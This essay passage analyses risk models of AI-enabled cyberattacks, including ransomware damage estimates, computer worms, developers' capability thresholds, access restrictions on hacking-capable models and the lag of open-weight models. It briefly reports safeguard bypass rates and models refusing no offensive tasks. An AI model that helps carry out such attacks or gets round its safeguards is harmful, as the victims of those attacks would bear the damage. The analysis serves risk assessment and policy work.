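SaferAI estimates the damage itself. Each of its nine models fixes an attacker's level on RAND's OC scale, a type of attack and a type of target:

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Redirecting invoice payments by email fraud | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| OC2 | Stealing data and demanding money | Data-rich organisations such as law firms |
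| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium firms |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A large electricity company |
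| OC5 | Espionage | A major weapons contractor |

In every model the expected damage is a product of four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, in the fifth model, which covers ransomware against smaller firms, Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They assume 10 criminal groups of about ten people, with each group making 200 attacks a year. An attack has to get through nine uncertain steps, each with a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, so the whole attack has a 6.4 percent chance of working. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million.

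10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

About four-fifths of the damage is the cost of recovery and the rest is ransom, so each group causes more than $10 million of damage a year but collects about $2.1 million. A model could make attacks much more harmful without greatly increasing the criminals' income.

Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. Murray and colleagues arrived at 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40, by assuming there were 700 ransomware affiliates and repeatedly estimating what share fitted the scenario. They settled on 200 attacks after getting estimates of 150 from the staff time available, 350 from past successes and 400 from how often a group needs to be paid. The estimate of 350 assumes that about 10 percent of attacks succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, the same calculation gives nearly 550, which is above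 their plausible range for the number of attacks.

As a check on the baseline, scaling the groups' ransom income up to all affiliates gives about $600 million a year. This is reasonably close to an outside estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024, which makes the baseline plausible as a whole, although errors in different factors could be cancelling each other out.

### The same attack with AI

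The estimates with AI cover two levels of capability. One is the best performance that Murray and colleagues could find in late 2025 on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The other is that of a hypothetical model that reliably solves every task in both sets.

| | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
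| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.95m |
| Product of these figures | $102m | About $260m | About $590m |
| Most likely total in the simulation | Not given | $103m | $196m |
| 90 percent range in the simulation | Not given | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

The report gives a most likely value for each factor and each step with AI but does not multiply them. Multiplying them as Murray and colleagues did for the baseline gives the 11 and 14 percent chances of success and the two larger products. By this rough method, the AI of late 2025 raises the expected damage about 2.5 times, and AI that solves every task raises it nearly six times. The chance of success contributes most to both increases.

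The simulated total of $103 million is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million, so the small gap between them does not show that the AI of late 2025 made no difference. The baseline comes from a single multiplication, while the simulated total is the peak of a lopsided distribution, in which a few very bad outcomes raise the average a great deal but hardly move the peak. Murray and colleagues compare averages when they calculate uplift.

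To carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times and records how often each total comes up. With the AI of late 2025, the top of the 90 percent range is about 200 times the bottom, so the estimate hardly narrows down the damage, though the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

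### Human and simulated experts

The figures with AI rest on expert judgement, because nobody has data linking a benchmark score to real losses. Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

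This took so much work that the panel covered only the ransomware model for smaller firms, which alone needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates for all nine models, answering as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. The figures in the table come from these simulated experts.

For the ransomware model, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying such estimates widens the gap. If two factors are each 70 percent lower, their product is 91 percent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were much higher, in some cases more than ten times as high. If the human experts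 are right, the totals in the table are far too low.

There are reasons to doubt both groups' estimates. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable model. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model.

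### Who gains, and from what

Across the nine models, no single factor explains most of the uplift, and the uplift does not consistently rise or fall with attacker level. The number of attacks per attacker is never the main factor. The simulated experts thought groups would hold back for fear of the police or run short of infrastructure.

The results for the weakest and strongest attackers look closer to what one would expect. The OC1 email fraud model had the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025, because AI could already help write personalized messages and gather information about victims. The total number of attacks rose most in this model and in the OC2 data-theft model. The chance of success did not improve in the data-theft model, so the extra damage came from the other factors.

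At the other end, the expected damage from OC5 espionage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled spies and get in their way. This is plausible, given the false findings that GTG-1002 had to check, but part of the fall is a statistical accident. For quantities, the simulation calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert gives a low estimate of 1, a best guess of 10 and a high estimate of 40, the weighted average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed ranges like this. The same problem affected the model of ransomware against large firms, the only other model in which damage fell.

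These results provide little evidence about substitution. Of the four factors, the number of attackers is the most closely related to it, but that number can also rise because skilled criminals switch to a more profitable kind of attack. A higher chance of success could come from either substitution or amplification.

Some experts on the human panel thought AI would bring weaker OC3 groups closer to the standard of stronger ones, which would mean AI substitutes for expertise within a single level. Others replied that any established OC3 group must already be skilled, and that the weaker groups may carry out few of the attacks. The experts also disagreed about newcomers. Some said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate is getting accepted. They pointed out that LockBit had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin, and that a model can't supply money or a reputation.

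Two pairs of models test capability improvement more directly, by estimating whether AI lets the same kind of attacker take on larger and better-defended targets. For ransomware, the estimated number of groups attacking small firms rises with AI, but the number attacking large firms increases little. For sabotage, more attackers try the large electricity company, but successful attacks increase less there than at the small one. Both results suggest that, in the simulated experts' estimates, AI helps groups more with targets already within reach.

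Capability assessment is not a separate factor in the expected damage, and multiplying the factors can leave out its value entirely. Suppose a model's advice lets a ransomware group skip 100 of the 187 attacks that would have failed. The group now makes 100 attacks instead of 200 and its chance of success doubles to 12.8 percent, so the expected damage stays the same. The damage rises only if the group uses the time it saved to attack someone else.

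### Worms and the people willing to release them

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research centre GovAI, gives more weight to whether people want to attack. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and the report studies worms that destroy or encrypt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms released in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked. They conclude that developing such code, which they call an "elite exploit", is the main technical obstacle to a worm of this kind.

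For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply ability by willingness to get the chance of an attack in a given year. They then combine the classes and multiply by the damage:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

Suppose states have a 5 percent chance each year of releasing a worm that would do $10 billion in damage, and nobody else is able to release one. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If AI gives individual hackers a 10 percent chance as well, the chance of at least one attack rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent, and the expected loss rises to $1.45 billion a year.

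Separating ability from willingness matters because many people may already have been willing to launch large attacks. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. Security then improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If individuals stopped mainly because they were no longer able to succeed, a model that restored their ability could bring the attacks back. The model would then clearly be substituting for the hackers' own expertise, unlike in most of SaferAI's scenarios.

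Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong records in forecasting contests. Respondents considered a hypothetical model that would let 25 percent of moderately skilled individual hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. Three results stand out:

- Combining the survey answers on ability and willingness with the report's own damage figures, such a model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.
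- The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.
- The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

Only 21 people answered the first round and 17 the second, of whom four were cybersecurity experts. They disagreed most about how willing states would be and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median expert expected AI to provide the hypothetical level of help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative after the jump in exploit development that came with Anthropic's Mythos model.

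Their formula could understate the risk from large classes because it treats all members of a class as equally able, although only a quarter of the hackers in the scenario succeed. Suppose there are 10,000 such hackers, 2,500 become able, and one in a thousand would release a worm. At least one hacker is then almost certainly willing, so multiplying by an ability of 25 percent gives a 25 percent chance of an attack. But on average 2.5 hackers would be both able and willing, so the chance that there is at least one is about 92 percent. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge a related weakness, saying that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

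### Whether the numbers mean anything

A benchmark score may be a poor guide to a real operation. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, even to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because some of its tasks involve encryption. Murray and colleagues admit that the benchmark is a poor fit for this purpose. Some of the human experts also doubted that a model's coding skill is good evidence of its skill at persuading a company to pay.

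The scores also rest on the assumption that a model that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. On BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, the best system had solved the tasks that SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To assign the system a single level, the researchers treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, and it got no direct credit for the three harder ones it had solved.

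Murray and colleagues reply that better evidence is often impossible to get. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which OC5 spies attack a weapons contractor with and without AI, and a trial can only test existing models. Benchmarks let experts estimate the effect of future models. That is a good reason to use some measure of capability, but not necessarily these two. Capture-the-flag scores have risen so much since 2025 that the column for AI that solves every task may describe current models better than the column for late 2025.

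It might be better to describe a model to experts in full and ask them how much damage it would cause, because they could then allow for effects that are left out when separate factors are simply multiplied together. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses push companies to improve their defences. The argument for estimating each factor separately is that narrow questions are easier to think about, and that two experts asked for a total may have different attacks in mind. Separate estimates also show where experts disagree. However, an expert may accept the estimate for every factor and still reject the total because they disagree with the formula used to combine them.

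Halstead and Righetti used both approaches and got results of the same order of magnitude. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same small group answered both kinds of question after reading the same background material.

Another objection concerns adoption. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that capability tests ignore how attackers behave, including whether they adopt the tools at all. SaferAI and GovAI both cite the paper in arguing for risk models, and Swanda co-wrote SaferAI's report. Even so, SaferAI's models assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to AI and uses it. If only half of the ransomware groups did, the product for late 2025 would fall from about $260 million to about $180 million. Adoption as slow as Hughes and colleagues saw on criminal forums up to the end of 2025 would therefore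 lower the estimate considerably.

GovAI's willingness factor only partly solves this. It accounts for whether someone who could release a worm would do so, but gaining that ability first takes three months of full-time work. Many people who would release a worm on impulse might never finish building one.

Murray and colleagues argue that explicit numbers at least make mistakes easier to find. If analysts predict a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, they know they need to revise their estimate. Smaller errors would be hard to detect, because losses vary so much for other reasons. Worldwide ransom payments fell by about 36 percent in 2024, for instance, while AI models were improving. A fall that large could easily hide a moderate increase caused by AI.

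## Who can get the strongest models, and what withholding them achieves

SaferAI assumes in its estimates that every attacker in a scenario has full access to AI, but during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use their best models for hacking. Open-weight models have reached a similar level about four to seven months later, so the limits mostly delay attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

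### How developers define too much help

AI developers decide in advance what level of hacking ability calls for more tests, stronger safeguards or a limited release. An industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), lists the thresholds that its member companies were using in February 2026. These are five of them, in shortened form:

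| Company | Attacker specified | What the model can do at this level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | None | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Google DeepMind | None | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
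| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level knowledge | Help this person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Microsoft ("High") | Low to medium skill | Give this person meaningful uplift in highly disruptive attacks |

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that companies mostly have low-skilled attackers in mind and generally leave out advanced state groups. That fits Amazon and Microsoft best, since they are mainly worried about substitution, though Microsoft does mention well-resourced experts at its highest level, "Critical". The other three companies' definitions would also cover a model that only made experts faster, and OpenAI's wording about bottlenecks is closer to amplification. A threshold based on beginners could miss a case like GTG-1002, where a professional group used Claude to save labour.

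Some of these thresholds are hard to apply. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which SaferAI could hardly narrow down even for a single ransomware scenario. Companies also have no agreed meaning for words such as "significant" and "meaningful". OpenAI's definition is easier to test because it describes what a model does by itself. The Astra models' success on the Zero Energy network appears to meet OpenAI's "High" level. OpenAI also has a "Critical" level, for models that can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a broad goal. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that it had not reached this level.

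"Critical" is also the only one of OpenAI's levels that clearly involves capability assessment, because a model given only a broad goal has to work out what is feasible. The definitions otherwise mostly cover finding flaws, building tools and carrying out attacks.

### From selected defenders to registered users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not sell it (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only selected defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's researchers call it the first model that could build sophisticated attack code from start to finish without help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They say Anthropic restricted access because it expected other models to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start.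 The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless request triggers the safeguards therefore still gets an answer, though probably a worse one. An attacker whose request triggers them also gets an answer, but no more help than the weaker model can provide.

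Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register to use their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration lets the AI company judge the customer as well as the request, which helps because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same thing. It also lets the company relax its safeguards for approved users. OpenAI made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

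### How far behind the open-weight models are

These controls do not work on models that people can download. The developer cannot monitor users, ban them or take the model back, and users can remove its safeguards. The restrictions therefore matter only while open-weight models are clearly worse at hacking than the restricted ones.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The estimate is based on an index that combines several hacking tests (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

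The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly smaller gap in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A follow-up, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concluded in December that the gap had broadly held while the abilities of open-weight models had risen:

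| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
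| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The two organisations' figures for the gap differ partly because AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. By AISI's method, Epoch AI's figure would be about five months.

The December result rests on too few attempts to show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 is better, but a large gap between them now seems unlikely. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

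Open-weight models lag behind closed ones less in general ability than in attack capability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on a general index, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Someone who used that figure to plan for attacks might expect them too soon.

The models attackers can get are several months behind the strongest ones, so withholding a model only delays their access to a given ability. Their tools keep improving even if the gap never closes. This is bad for an organisation with old, unpatched systems, because its safety depends on what attackers can do now, not on how far they trail the best model.

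By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had caught up with some of the models used in earlier cases. The beginner who breached 14 companies used Claude Opus 4.5, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as that model on AISI's simulated networks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 also matched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest. An open-weight model could therefore probably have done much of the same work by June 2026, and restricting newer closed models does not prevent that.

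### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried to make the model itself less dangerous before releasing it. The company had noticed that the model got better at hacking with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

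Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills on a test of writing attack code for recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without that cut solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, the released model solved 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

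The removal doubled the number of tasks the model failed, from about 10 in 100 to 19, but a model that solves 81 percent of such tasks can still do a great deal of harm. The removal cancelled only 9.5 points, about a sixth, of a 57-point gain over Kimi K3. Moonshot made that gain in roughly three months, so regaining 9.5 points at a steady pace would take about two weeks. The real delay may be longer, because the last tasks on a test are usually the hardest, but the removal still causes only a short delay and does not prevent the gain.

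Moonshot says it wants only to keep open-weight models from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It may have met that goal, but attackers can use other models. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so a threat group could already get part of what Moonshot had removed. Data removal would probably achieve more if every developer of strong open-weight models did it.

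The small effect also suggests that much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill. A developer could presumably remove more of a model's attack skill only by making it worse at programming, which few would want to do.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic, a competitor, later tested those safeguards, and Fasano and colleagues report that 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts to get past them succeeded. The same attempts all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Even good safeguards would have been hard to enforce once people had downloaded the weights, and two weeks gave defenders little time for repairs.

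### What defenders gained from the delay

Mythos Preview's users had a head start of about five to seven months. GLM-5.3's weights were released less than five months after the April announcement, but it scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, followed in November. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have looked for the same 10,000 flaws before anyone had repaired them. This is the best argument for the restriction, though nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

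The benefit depends on users fixing the flaws they find. Verizon found that repairs are slow, so many of the flaws that Glasswing's users discovered may stay open long after attackers get similar models.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The computing cost $1,000, which is the most an OC1 attacker can spend on RAND's scale. A head start is therefore most useful when the software's maker can deliver fixes almost as soon as it publishes them.

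By October, security teams were facing a wave of newly disclosed flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this is when AI's hacking risks began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency responders looks like "the system working", since more people were repairing software. Both could be true, because disclosures help attackers as well as defenders, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

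Restrictions also hold back people who have no skill of their own, such as SOCRadar's operator, who stopped after losing access to the model. Refusals slowed some participants in RAND's trial but seldom stopped the attackers in the recovered logs. Open-weight models do not remove this barrier completely. A home computer cannot run a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a beginner would probably depend on a company that hosts it, and that company could cut them off.

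### The costs of restricting access

Restrictions most clearly hurt lawful defenders outside the approved group. They need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and building the attack is often the most convincing way to find out. In August, Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that developers of free software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai benefits from this argument because it is promoting an open-weight model, but the concern is real. A small team that maintains widely used software may have more to repair than a large company and less chance of getting through a registration process.

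Some researchers say they can find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios. If they are right, they lose little when it is withheld, but so do equally skilled attackers. The benefit of restricting it would then come mainly from denying it to people who could not find the flaws themselves and would use it as a substitute for expertise.

Attackers can also switch models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could make more difference than one that excels at a single skill. This agrees with the forum research of Hughes and colleagues. A good model that nobody can switch off may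 therefore matter more to these criminals than access to the very best one.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That seems right for attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. It was not yet true of the hardest attacks in December, when the two Astra models could get through the Zero Energy network but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, so organisations with networks like Zero Energy may have only months to prepare.
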